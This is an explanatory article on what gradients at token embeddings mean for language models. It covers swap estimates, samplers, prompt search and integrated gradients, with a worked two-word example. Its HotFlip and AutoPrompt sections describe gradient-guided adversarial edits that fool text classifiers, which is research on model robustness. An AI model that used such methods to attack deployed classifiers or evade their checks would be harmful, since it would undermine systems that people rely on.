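# What gradients at token embeddings mean when text can only change token by token

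## Tokens, embeddings and gradients

A token gradient is the derivative of a language model's output with respect to the vector that represents one piece of the input text. Researchers use these gradients to score how much an output depends on each word of a prompt, and to search for words that would change the output. A derivative describes the effect of arbitrarily small changes, but text can only change by whole tokens. A writer can replace "good" with "great", delete it or put another word beside it, but cannot make it one per cent more like "great". People who work with token gradients therefore disagree about what they mean. Some read them as estimates of what swapping a token would do, some as single samples from a path along which gradients need to be summed, and some only as measures of local sensitivity. Others hold that they have no meaning for text.

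### From text to vectors

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that "word" is a simplification, because the models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

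A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can take in. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, give two reasons for building this list from word parts. First, Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not mark word boundaries with spaces, so it is unclear which words a list would contain. Second, the number of distinct words in a collection of text keeps rising as the collection grows, so a list of whole words would always miss some. Word parts can combine to form words that are not on the list.

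A neural network computes with numbers, so a language model first converts each token into a vector, called its token embedding. The model stores these vectors as the rows of an embedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, W has 248,320 rows, and it has 1,024 columns in the version that the online tutorial *Embeddings* demonstrates. Each token has an index that identifies its row. In Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Transformers*, the phrase "Thanks for all the" becomes the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, and the model looks up those four rows. Many models then add a second vector to each row to mark the token's position in the text.

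The same lookup can also be written as a multiplication. Let xᵢ be a one-hot vector for the token at position i: as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else. Then the embedding eᵢ is

eᵢ = Wᵀxᵢ

because the product adds up all the rows of W, each weighted by the matching entry of xᵢ, and every weight but one is zero. The result is identical to the lookup. The difference is that an index is a whole number, and no derivative exists with respect to the choice of a row, while a matrix product has a derivative with respect to every entry of the vector. *Typhoon* (2023), a method for choosing which tokens to hide from a model during training, replaces the lookup with the product for this reason. So do programs that search for effective prompts, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, explain.

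### The gradient at a token

A gradient is computed for a single number, but a language model outputs many, so the first step is to choose which number to differentiate. One option is a logit, the score that the model's last layer produces for each token in the vocabulary, which can be any real number. Another is a probability. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so that the values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A classifier that labels film reviews works the same way, with one logit per label. With only two labels, a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into the probability of a positive review. A third option is the logarithm of the probability, which suits answers of several tokens because the log-probabilities of successive tokens add up to that of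 the whole answer. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their gradient scores, sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer option of a multiple-choice question.

The choice between logit and probability affects what the gradient measures. Softmax ties the probabilities together, so a class's probability also rises when another class's logit falls. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for the image that an image classifier would score highest for a given class. They used the logit because a search on the probability could succeed by lowering the other classes' logits. When they tried the probability, the images were less distinct.

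Call the chosen output f. The gradient at position i is

gᵢ = ∂f/∂eᵢ

a vector of d numbers, one for each coordinate of the embedding. Each number is the rate at which f changes as that coordinate changes and everything else stays the same. For a very small shift δ of the embedding, f changes by about δ·gᵢ, the inner product of the two vectors. *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering a model's behaviour while it runs, defines its plainest token score as this gradient, with either a logit or a loss (the error that training reduces) as f.

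One way to approximate gᵢ is to nudge each coordinate in turn and rerun the model. For a text of 20 tokens with 1,024 coordinates each, this takes 20,481 runs, including one without a nudge. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients for training, applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers and yields gᵢ for all positions in one backward pass. The gradient with respect to the token embedding is the same as the gradient with respect to its sum with the position vector, because the position vector is constant. Each gᵢ is specific to one position in one text. The same word with different neighbours generally has a different gradient, because the layers above mix information across positions.

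Applying the chain rule once more, from the embedding back to the one-hot vector, gives the one-hot gradient:

∂f/∂xᵢ = W gᵢ

The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at position i has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the inner product of that token's embedding with gᵢ, the gradient at the position's input embedding. A single backward pass therefore gives a number for every token that could stand at position i, not just the one already there. Interpreting gradients as estimates of what swapping tokens would do starts from these numbers.

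To rank the tokens of a text, a researcher has to reduce the d numbers in gᵢ to a single number. The gradient norm, ‖gᵢ‖, is the length of the vector. It equals the fastest rate at which f can change as the embedding moves in any direction, and it has no sign. A similar measure is the average of the absolute values of the d coordinates, which *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) adopts from a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues.

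Gradient times input is the inner product eᵢ·gᵢ, which can be positive or negative. If eᵢ is multiplied by 1 + ε, eᵢ·gᵢ is the rate at which f changes with ε at ε = 0. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which traces a model's outputs back to its training text, uses this rescaling to define the influence of an input token, but describes the right definition as "a little ambiguous". Gradient times input also equals the one-hot gradient's entry for the token actually present, because that token's row of W is eᵢ. *Typhoon* uses this entry, and *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* (2022) uses its absolute value for single characters.

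### From pixels to words

Gradient scores for text come from earlier work on classifiers of images and other numerical data. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed explaining a single decision by the gradient of the class probability at the input. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks, using the logit instead of the probability. They kept the largest absolute derivative over each pixel's colour channels and called the resulting picture a saliency map.

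A small change to an image produces another image. In an invented example from Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues' *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the red value of one pixel in a cat photograph rises from 232 to 233, and the classifier's score for "cat" falls from 96.5 to 96.4 per cent. Larger steps can also work. Baehrens and colleagues moved 16-by-16-pixel scans of the handwritten digit 2 in equal steps along the gradient towards the class of eights. The missing strokes of the 8 gradually filled in. Some of the twos never became eights, but every step produced a picture that a person could inspect.

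Another of their tests was closer to the situation in text. The inputs were molecules, described by counts of 142 chemical substructures, and the classifier predicted whether a molecule causes mutations in DNA. The counts are whole numbers, but the method treats them as continuous. When the researchers ranked the substructures by average gradient, nine of the ten that chemists already associated with mutations were near the top. A derivative can evidently give the right direction for a feature that changes only in whole steps. However, the test covered directions and ranks averaged over 4,512 compounds, not how large an effect adding one substructure to one molecule has.

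Unlike counts, token embeddings don't lie on an ordered scale where "one more" is the next step up. The network takes a text of n tokens as n vectors. It can compute an output for any values in those vectors, so the derivative is well defined, but only finitely many of those values correspond to a text. With ten tokens from a vocabulary of 30,522, there are about 7 × 10⁴⁴ possible texts, each an isolated point.

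*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the gaps between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a small version of Google's BERT language model. For each token, it gives the distance to the nearest other token, defined as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The smallest distance is 0.030, the median is 0.106, and four fifths of the tokens have distances between 0.072 and 0.134. The paper analyses shifts of 0.001 to 0.002, at most 7 per cent of the smallest gap, and presents them as a model of continuous attacks on the embeddings, not of word substitutions. The figures do not apply to other models, whose embeddings have different scales, but any finite set of distinct vectors has gaps.

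An infinitesimal step from a token embedding ends at a vector that belongs to no token, and rounding that vector to the nearest token leaves the text unchanged. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) shifted embeddings by a measurable amount and then looked up the vocabulary token closest in direction to each shifted vector. This returned the original tokens, even where the vectors had moved substantially. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that infinitesimal changes are undefined for someone who can only send text to a model and read its replies, and that the smallest possible change is to substitute the nearest neighbouring token.

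Text can change by replacement, deletion or insertion, the edits Jurafsky and Martin use to measure the distance between two strings. A replacement keeps the number of positions the same, so it is a jump between two points in the same space. Blanking a word with a neutral token is also a replacement. Deletion and insertion change the number of vectors and shift every later token to a new position, and gᵢ has no coordinate for these changes. In one prompt-search program that Cardoso and colleagues tested, gradients guided half of the edits, all of them replacements, while the tokens for insertions came from the model's own predictions of what would fit.

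### A two-word model

The definitions are easier to check on a model small enough to compute by hand. Its vocabulary has three tokens, and each embedding is a single number: 4 for "great", 2 for "good" and −2 for "dull". Every text has two tokens. The logit z for a positive review is the sum of the two embeddings, and the probability p is sigmoid(z). The formula accepts any pair of numbers, and so any point on a plane, but only nine of those points correspond to texts.

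For "great good", z = 4 + 2 = 6 and p = 0.9975. Raising either embedding by a tiny amount raises z by the same amount, so the gradient of the logit is 1 at both positions. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the gradient of the probability is 0.00247 at both. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p, which is also 0.00247 to three figures because p is so close to 1.

| Output for "great good" | Value | Gradient at either position | Gradient times input, "great" | Gradient times input, "good" |
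|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.9975 | 0.00247 | 0.00987 | 0.00493 |
| Log-probability | −0.00248 | 0.00247 | 0.00989 | 0.00495 |

The gradient norm is the same for both words, whichever output is used, while gradient times input is twice as large for "great" as for "good". The one-hot gradient of the logit is the list of embeddings (4, 2 and −2) at either position.

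The logit is linear in the embeddings, so its gradient exactly predicts the effect of a change of any size. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that in a linear model, the effect of a small change to a feature and the effect of switching it off differ only by a factor of the feature's value. Setting the embedding of "great" to zero lowers z by exactly 4, which is its gradient times input, although no token in the vocabulary has a zero embedding. The probability is not linear in the embeddings. The sigmoid is almost flat at z = 6, so the probability's gradient for the same two words is about 400 times smaller than the logit's. This flatness, called saturation, leads some researchers to sum gradients along a path.

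## The view that the gradient estimates the effect of swapping a token

People who write programs that search for text often use token gradients to estimate how the output would change if they swapped in a different token at some position, without running the model on the new text. On this view, it does not matter that text cannot change by small amounts, because the gradient predicts the effect of a large change, a token swap, that anyone can make and then measure.

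### Deriving the swap estimate

The forecast starts from the one-hot gradient Wgᵢ. Its entry for token v is wᵥ·gᵢ, where wᵥ is v's row of W. This is because raising v's entry in the one-hot vector by a small ε moves the embedding by εwᵥ, which changes the output f by about ε(wᵥ·gᵢ).

A replacement changes two entries of the one-hot vector. The old token's entry falls from 1 to 0, and the new token's entry rises from 0 to 1. If f changed at a constant rate all the way, the effect would be the new token's entry of the one-hot gradient minus the old token's entry:

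f(new text) − f(old text) ≈ (w_new − w_old)·gᵢ

The right-hand side is the swap estimate. It is the same inner product δ·gᵢ that gives the effect of a very small shift δ in the embedding, but here δ is the full difference between two tokens' embeddings.

The gradient is attractive because it estimates the effects of swaps with far less computation than measuring them exactly. For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass give 20 × 50,000, or a million, estimates. Twenty of these are for the token already in place and equal zero. Measuring the rest exactly would take almost a million forward passes. The inner products add little computation because they need about as many multiplications as the model's last layer, as Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) point out in *AutoPrompt*. For comparison, Xu, Alnegheimish and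 colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, tried every word of a 30,000-word vocabulary at every position of news texts that averaged 43 words, which took 720 seconds per text.

### Why only differences between entries matter

The entries of a one-hot vector always add up to 1, and swapping a token moves that 1 from the old token's entry to the new one's. The estimated effect of the swap is the new token's gradient entry minus the old token's, so adding the same constant to every entry of the gradient doesn't change any of the estimates.

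A single entry can change even when the model's outputs do not. In the two-word model, "great" has the embedding 4, "good" has 2 and "dull" has −2, and the logit is the sum of the two embeddings in the text. If we add 10 to all three embeddings and subtract 20 from the logit, the model gives the same output for every text, and its gradient is still 1. But gradient times input for "great", the entry for the token already present, rises from 4 to 14. The estimate for swapping "great" for "dull" stays at −6.

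In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) studied the same problem in networks that read DNA, where the one-hot vector has four entries. Vectors whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1 form a flat surface, the simplex. The network is never trained on inputs off this surface, so its slope in the direction that leaves it can be arbitrary. To correct for this, they subtracted the mean of the gradient's entries at each position from each of those entries. In networks trained on synthetic DNA, where they knew which patterns mattered, the correction consistently made the gradient maps more accurate. Between 20 and 40 per cent of positions had gradients that pointed more than 30 degrees off the simplex.

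The corrected entry for the token in place is the average estimated loss from replacing that token with one drawn at random from the vocabulary. In the two-word model, the estimated loss from replacing "great" is 0 for "great" itself, 2 for "good" and 6 for "dull", so the corrected entry is their average, 2.67.

The data lie only at the corners of the simplex, so Majdandzic and colleagues are generous in describing the slope along it as supported by data. In training, the network sees neither points off the simplex nor mixtures between its corners, such as half "great" and half "dull". The correction removes the part of the gradient that no swap uses, but it cannot make the remaining part a good predictor of the network's output at another corner.

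### Local linearity and its error

The swap estimate is exact only if f changes in proportion to the embedding over the whole distance between the two tokens. This assumption is local linearity. When it fails, there is a limit on how wrong the estimate can be. Let Δ = w_new − w_old, and let φ(t) be the output when the embedding has covered a fraction t of the straight line from the old token to the new one. Taylor's theorem gives

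φ(1) = φ(0) + φ′(0) + ½φ″(τ)

for some τ between 0 and 1, provided that f has a second derivative along the line. The term φ′(0) is the swap estimate, so ½φ″(τ) is its error. The second derivative φ″ equals the curvature of f along the line times the squared length of Δ. If M is the largest curvature on the segment, ignoring its sign, then

|error| ≤ ½ M ‖w_new − w_old‖²

At the same curvature, the gradient's estimate can have four times the error when the swapped tokens are twice as far apart. A researcher who takes a derivative can usually make the step smaller until the error is negligible, but with text the vocabulary fixes the size of the step.

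In the two-word model, the gradient predicts the effect of a swap perfectly for the logit but very poorly for the probability of a positive review. For the text "great good", the gradient at the first position is 1 for the logit and 0.00247 for the probability.

| Swap at the first position | Output | Swap estimate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" to "good" | Logit | −2 | −2 |
| "great" to "dull" | Logit | −6 | −6 |
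| "great" to "good" | Probability | −0.0049 | −0.0155 |
| "great" to "dull" | Probability | −0.0148 | −0.4975 |

The logit is linear, so the gradient's estimates of changes in it are exact. "Dull good" has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5, so replacing "great" with "dull" lowers the probability by 0.4975, about 34 times the estimate. The estimate is too small because the sigmoid is nearly flat where the gradient is taken and steep further along the line. The sigmoid's largest curvature is 0.096 and the squared distance is 36, so the error bound is ½ × 0.096 × 36, or about 1.73, which is not useful because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

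However, the estimates for the probability are in the right order. "Dull" lowers the probability more than "good" does, as predicted. The order stays the same because the probability always rises with the logit, even where it rises very slowly. A program searching for the most damaging word would pick "dull" using either output.

### HotFlip

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) used the swap estimate to find adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier errs. Their main target was a classifier that reads text character by character, so the swaps were like typos. In one example, the classifier labels a news item about the township of Soweto "World" with 57 per cent confidence. After "mood" is changed to "mooP", it labels the item "Sci/Tech" with 95 per cent confidence.

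HotFlip represents a flip from character a to character b as a vector with −1 at a's index, 1 at b's index and 0 everywhere else. The inner product of this vector with the one-hot gradient is a directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes along that direction:

∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

Here J is the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong, and the superscripts mark the entries for b and a. The expression is the swap estimate with J as the output, and the flip with the highest value is the most promising. The method also handles insertions and deletions by treating them as sequences of flips.

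One flip is often not enough, so HotFlip uses beam search to find a set of flips that work well together. At every step, it keeps a fixed number b of partly altered texts instead of only the best one, and runs a forward and a backward pass on each. It scores a sequence of flips by summing their estimates, each computed from the gradient at the text produced by the earlier flips.

For r flips, this takes a number of passes proportional to b × r. Measuring every possible flip would take L × |V| times as many, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For a 200-character text and an alphabet of 70 characters, that is 14,000 times as many.

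Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on news items in four classes. They used a beam search of width 10 and allowed it to change at most 10 per cent of the characters. It could not turn one known word into another, since that would be more likely to alter the meaning. The search fooled the classifier on more than 90 per cent of the items, even when success required 90 per cent confidence in the wrong label. When 50 per cent confidence was enough, it changed 4.18 per cent of the characters on average. Taking the single best flip at each step worked less well, and random character changes worked much less well. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49 to 85.71 per cent.

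Training a classifier on HotFlip's flips to make it more robust cut the attack's success rate from 98.16 to 69.32 per cent. Training with small gradient-based shifts of the character embeddings, which correspond to no text, cut it only to 87.43 per cent. The test used HotFlip's own attack, which favours a classifier trained on flips. But that classifier also made fewer errors on unaltered text, with an error rate of 7.65 per cent against 8.03 per cent for the one trained on shifts.

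The results for whole words were modest. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review ought to change the label, so it would not count as fooling the classifier. The researchers therefore allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align and is 1 when they point the same way. They also excluded very common words such as "the", and other forms of the same word. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2 per cent of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, "good" became "terrific" in a review that was negative overall.

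The similarity rule also helps the estimate, although that was not its purpose. Two embeddings of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 times that length apart, compared with 1.41 times for two at right angles. The error bound grows with the squared distance, so at the same curvature it is a fifth as large for the similar pair. The low yield is not evidence that the estimate fails for words, because the rules left few swaps to choose from.

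### Gibbs-with-Gradients

A second use of the estimate is sampling. Suppose a model gives each text x a score f(x), and we want to draw texts with probability proportional to e^f(x). Gibbs sampling, a standard method, picks a position, scores the text with each possible token there, and draws one of those tokens according to the scores. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, updating a single position takes 10,000 runs of the model.

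The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm needs fewer runs per step. It proposes one change, from x to x′, and accepts it with probability

min{1, exp(f(x′) − f(x)) · q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)}

where q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. If it rejects the change, the text stays as it was. The ratio of the two q values corrects for proposals that favour one direction over the other. With this rule, the long-run frequencies are right for any reasonable way of making proposals, but poor proposals lead to many rejections. Zanella (2017), in *Informed proposals for local MCMC in discrete spaces*, analysed proposals that take the scores of neighbouring texts into account. A good choice is to propose each neighbour with a probability proportional to exp(½(f(x′) − f(x))). However, this requires the score of every neighbour.

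*Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact difference f(x′) − f(x) in this formula with the swap estimate. In its method, Gibbs-with-Gradients, one gradient yields estimates for all replacements at all positions, and the sampler draws one replacement with probability proportional to the exponential of half its estimate. The model then runs on the new text to get the true f(x′) and a new gradient, from which the sampler computes the probability of proposing the reverse swap. The acceptance rule uses both f(x′) and this probability. If the estimate was far too high, the true score usually leads to a rejection. Errors in the estimates slow the sampler but do not distort the long-run frequencies of the sampled texts.

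How much time they cost depends on how smooth f is. Grathwohl and colleagues assume that the gradient of f is Lipschitz continuous with a constant L, which means that between any two inputs the gradient changes by at most L times their distance. They prove that each step is then at least c times as efficient as a step with exact differences, where

c = exp(−½LD²)

and D is the largest distance between the current input and a candidate. The proof starts from the same error bound as above, with L in place of the largest curvature. In an Ising model, a grid of binary variables that influence their neighbours, a weak connection strength of 0.1 gives c = 0.67 for a grid of any size. For a token swap, the squared distance between two one-hot vectors is always 2, so c = exp(−L). This is 0.37 for L = 1 but only 0.007 for L = 5. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a network whose gradient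 changes quickly, and a function with sharp corners has no finite L at all. Grathwohl and colleagues conclude that when the same distribution can be written as several continuous functions, the best choice is the one with the smallest L.

Their evidence on text is preliminary. They trained a network to score sentences of up to 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so the sampler chose among up to 200,000 possible swaps at each step. It accepted just above 70 per cent of its proposals during training. The researchers calculated that this made it at least 3,500 times as efficient as Gibbs sampling. The acceptance rate suggests that the estimates were useful, but it does not measure their accuracy, because acceptance also depends on how likely the reverse swap is. The network was a small recurrent one, an older design than the transformer, and its training relied on the sampler's own output.

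The comparison with continuous methods bears more directly on what the gradient means. Earlier samplers also used gradients for discrete data, but they moved through a continuous version of the problem and converted the result back at the end. Grathwohl and colleagues found that these methods did not scale beyond about 200 dimensions on restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of network with binary inputs. Their own sampler uses the gradient to choose jumps between valid inputs, and it did not get worse as the dimension grew.

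*Plug & Play Directed Evolution of Proteins with Gradient-based Discrete MCMC* (Emami, Perreault and colleagues, 2022) applies the scheme to proteins, which are strings of 20 kinds of amino acid. A protein of 400 amino acids has about 2 × 10¹⁷ variants that differ from it in exactly five places. The sampler draws several substitutions in a row from one gradient, then accepts or rejects them together. One of the scoring models was a protein language model with 650 million parameters. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) uses a related proposal distribution for text generation, applying a softmax over the vocabulary to the gradient times the difference between the new and current one-hot vectors.

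### Adding curvature

A first-order estimate for several simultaneous swaps is just the sum of the estimates for each swap alone. It cannot represent a case like "not bad", where each word on its own might lower a review's score but the pair raises it. Rhodes and Gutmann (2022), in *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces*, name this as one of two limits of Gibbs-with-Gradients. The other is that it changes only one position per step. Their remedy for the missing interactions is a second-order approximation:

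f(s) ≈ f(sₜ) + ∇f(sₜ)·(s − sₜ) + ½(s − sₜ)ᵀΣ(s − sₜ)

where sₜ is the current state, s is a candidate and Σ is a matrix that describes how pairs of variables interact.

The natural choice for Σ is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives at the current state. Zhou and Tan (2025) explain in *Preconditioned Discrete-HAMS* that computing it at every step takes a lot of computation, so they, like Rhodes and Gutmann, use one fixed matrix for all states. Rhodes and Gutmann estimate theirs from samples drawn early in the run and rescale it as they go. If the rescaling factor falls to zero, the sampler is first-order again. For text, even a single full matrix would be enormous, because 20 positions and 50,000 tokens give a million one-hot entries and therefore a trillion matrix entries.

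The fixed matrix captures interactions only to the extent that they are the same everywhere, so the samplers keep the accept-or-reject step. Zhou and Tan's sampler never rejects a proposal if f is exactly quadratic and the matrix matches it. In their experiments, which used standard statistical distributions rather than text, it outperformed first-order samplers. Another extension, *Efficient Informed Proposals for Discrete Distributions via Newton's Series Approximation* (2023), estimates the effect of discrete moves with Newton's series, which uses finite differences where a Taylor series uses derivatives. Its test problems included text summarization.

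### Searching for prompts

AutoPrompt, a program by Shin and colleagues, searches for prompts that bring out what a language model has learned. It works with models that fill in a blank, such as BERT. To classify a film review, for instance, the program appends a few "trigger" tokens and a blank to the review and reads the label from the words the model predicts for the blank. The trigger tokens are the same for all reviews and start out as mask tokens, the placeholders such models use for hidden words.

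At each step, AutoPrompt computes the gradient of the correct label's log-probability with respect to the embedding at one trigger position. It ranks the vocabulary by wᵥ·gᵢ and keeps the k tokens with the highest values. The formula omits the old token's embedding, which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect the ranking. AutoPrompt then runs the model on a different batch of reviews with each of the k candidates in place and keeps the best one. In the sentiment experiments, k was 10 or 100.

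The prompt that the search found for the model RoBERTa contains the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With this prompt, RoBERTa labelled 91.4 per cent of test reviews correctly, against 85.2 per cent with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. For BERT, the figures were 82.3 and 63.2 per cent. The search used both the gradient and the k extra runs, and these results do not separate their contributions.

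To find all single-word replacements that change a BERT classifier's label, Xu and colleagues replace the original word with a mask token and take the gradient there instead of at the original word. The estimate for word w is the classifier's log-probability on the masked text plus the inner product of this gradient with w_w − w_mask. This takes one forward and one backward pass per position, whereas the ordinary estimate takes one of each for the whole text.

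In the two-word model, the extra computation makes the estimate more accurate. Let a mask token have the embedding 0. With the mask in place of "great", the logit is 2, the probability is 0.881 and its gradient is 0.105. The estimate for "dull" is 0.881 − 2 × 0.105, or 0.671. The true value is 0.5, so the error is 0.17, compared with 0.48 for the estimate from "great". The error is smaller because the mask is closer to "dull" than "great" is, and the sigmoid is steeper at the mask.

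Xu and colleagues' program uses the estimates to set the order in which the classifier tests the replacements. After a set number of failures in a row, between 128 and 2,048 in their experiments, the program stops using that ranking and tries words that have already changed the label of many other texts. For the same computing time, the version with masks came closer to the results of an exhaustive search than the version without them.

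### Shortlisting and checking

The defence of the swap estimate in all these programs is that it only has to put useful replacements near the top of a list, and the model then runs on the altered text. AutoPrompt scores its k candidates on real data, Xu and colleagues' program tests each replacement on the classifier, and Gibbs-with-Gradients uses the true score to accept or reject. HotFlip ranks by estimates alone during the search, but it counts a success only when the classifier mislabels the finished text. An estimate that is too high wastes one run, and an error that scales every estimate by the same factor does not change the ranking.

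This protection only covers estimates that are too high. If the estimate for a good replacement is too low, the token may never reach the shortlist, and no later run will reveal the mistake. Gibbs-with-Gradients is less prone to this because it gives every swap some chance of being proposed. Missing some good replacements is usually acceptable in a search, since finding one is enough.

A successful search is weak evidence that the individual estimates are accurate, because even a rough ranking will find a replacement that works if there are many of them. The accuracy of the estimates has to be measured directly. In an exhaustive search, Xu and colleagues paired every correctly labelled text in their sample with every word in the vocabulary and checked whether substituting the word at any position could change the label. It could in about 9 per cent of the pairs for news items and 16 per cent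 for film reviews.

An attribution score is a number meant to show how much a token contributed to the output. If a researcher computes the swap estimate for a neutral token and reports it as the importance of the original word, no later run of the model corrects it. In the two-word model, a program searching for the most damaging replacement would shortlist "dull", run the model and record the true fall of 0.4975. A researcher who used only the gradient would estimate the fall at 0.0148, making the word "great" seem hardly to matter.

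A recent method for training language models depends on such unchecked scores. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) start from a reward model, a network that rates each step of a written solution to a problem. They want to distribute each rating among the step's tokens. They define a token's influence as the change in the rating when a padding token, which carries almost no content, replaces it. They approximate this influence by gᵢ·(eᵢ − e_pad), the swap estimate with the opposite sign. This takes one forward and one backward pass instead of a separate run for each token.

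Wu and colleagues acknowledge that scores of this kind can be "inherently noisy or imprecise", and their method limits the effect of errors. Every token receives the full rating of its step, plus a bonus or penalty that is proportional to its share of the total influence and is at most half the rating. In a step of 100 tokens, the average adjustment is half a per cent of the rating. Because only shares count, an error that shrinks all the scores by the same factor has no effect, but errors that differ between tokens still send reward to the wrong ones.

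A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 53.8 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 48.0 per cent when trained only on whether the final answer was right. This shows that the complete reward is useful for training. But training with this method also used the step ratings, so the comparison does not show that the token scores match the effects of real replacements.

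The missing check takes little compute for a single explanation, since replacing each token of a 20-token text in turn with a padding token takes 20 runs. It would take far more in training, where the model writes eight solutions to every problem and a single step can contain hundreds or thousands of tokens, each of which would need its own run.

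## The view that gradients must be summed along a path because networks saturate

In the two-word model, the swap estimate for replacing "great" with "dull" is 34 times too small because the gradient comes from a flat part of the sigmoid. Some researchers conclude that one gradient, taken at the text itself, is not enough. They start from a neutral input, move towards the actual text in small steps and add up the gradients at each step. On this view, an ordinary token gradient is a single sample from the end of the path, and often a poor one because the output may have stopped changing by then.

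*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) set out this argument and tested it on images, molecules and text. When a network is saturated, meaning its output is nearly flat around the actual input, the output can depend heavily on a feature whose gradient is tiny. A few months earlier, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) had made a similar point about single units. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, z), so its gradient is zero whenever z is negative, but the fact that the unit is off can still matter to the layers above.

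### Saturation in an image network

Sundararajan and colleagues took their main example from Google's Inception network, which has 22 layers and sorts images into 1,000 classes. It labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with the largest gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Either the network relied on those regions or the gradients were misleading. When they blacked out parts of the regions and ran the network again, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network evidently did not need those pixels.

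To find out how common saturation is, they multiplied every pixel value in each of 30 random images by a number α. At α = 0 the image is black, and at α = 1 it is the original. They plotted the probability of the predicted class against α, and every curve flattened as α rose. Most were flat by α = 0.2. This included images whose final probability was well below 1.

Differentiating the logit avoids the problem in the two-word model, but it would not have helped with Inception, whose logits flattened too. Inception's intermediate layers also flattened. In the deepest one examined, the activations at any α above 0.6 pointed in almost the same direction as those for the full image. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that successful training causes this. In their account, the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features and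 the input lies far from the boundary between classes.

Two tests compared the plain gradient with the summed gradients, which the researchers call integrated gradients. In the first, they blacked out the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels, a tenth of each image, in 150 images. The class score fell further when they ranked the pixels by integrated gradients. The second test used another 100 images, in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Integrated gradients put a larger share of the total score inside the box for 82 of these, and the average difference over all 100 was 8.4 percentage points.

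Neither test is decisive. In the first, the score may fall simply because blacked-out images look unlike anything in the training data, as the researchers acknowledge. That test also favours integrated gradients, because their path starts from a black image and they measure what each pixel adds to it, whereas a plain gradient concerns small changes in brightness. The second test relies on the boxes, but a network may legitimately use the background outside them.

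### Saturation in a language model

The text experiment used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads words one at a time and updates a memory after each. It predicted the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. The researchers took the first ten words from each of 20 random sections of the test data, multiplied all ten embeddings by the same α, and plotted the probability of the predicted next word.

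All but one of the curves began near zero at α = 0, fluctuated in the middle and flattened near α = 1. In the exception, the predicted word was the placeholder for words outside the vocabulary, and the network gave it a substantial probability even when all the embeddings were zero. These curves are less regular than the image curves, which mostly rise early and then stay level.

Sundararajan and colleagues then scored the words in two sentences. The first begins "the shareholders claimed more than", and the network gives "than" a probability of 0.5307.

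| Score for predicting "than" | "the" | "shareholders" | "claimed" | "more" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 | 0.5322 |
| Plain gradient | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 | 0.0031 |

Integrated gradients give "more" by far the highest score, which makes sense because "than" often follows it in English. With the plain gradient, "more" scores slightly below zero and "claimed" ranks first.

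The second sentence is "and N minutes after the ual trading halt came news that the ual group", where N replaces a number and "ual" is the stock-market name of United Airlines' parent company. The network gives the second "ual" a probability of only 0.0062. Integrated gradients give the first "ual" a score of 0.0042, about twice that of the next-highest word, "after". The first "ual" ranks only fourth by the size of the plain gradient, behind "after", "halt" and "news". The predicted probability is far below 1, so the top of the softmax curve cannot explain the small gradients.

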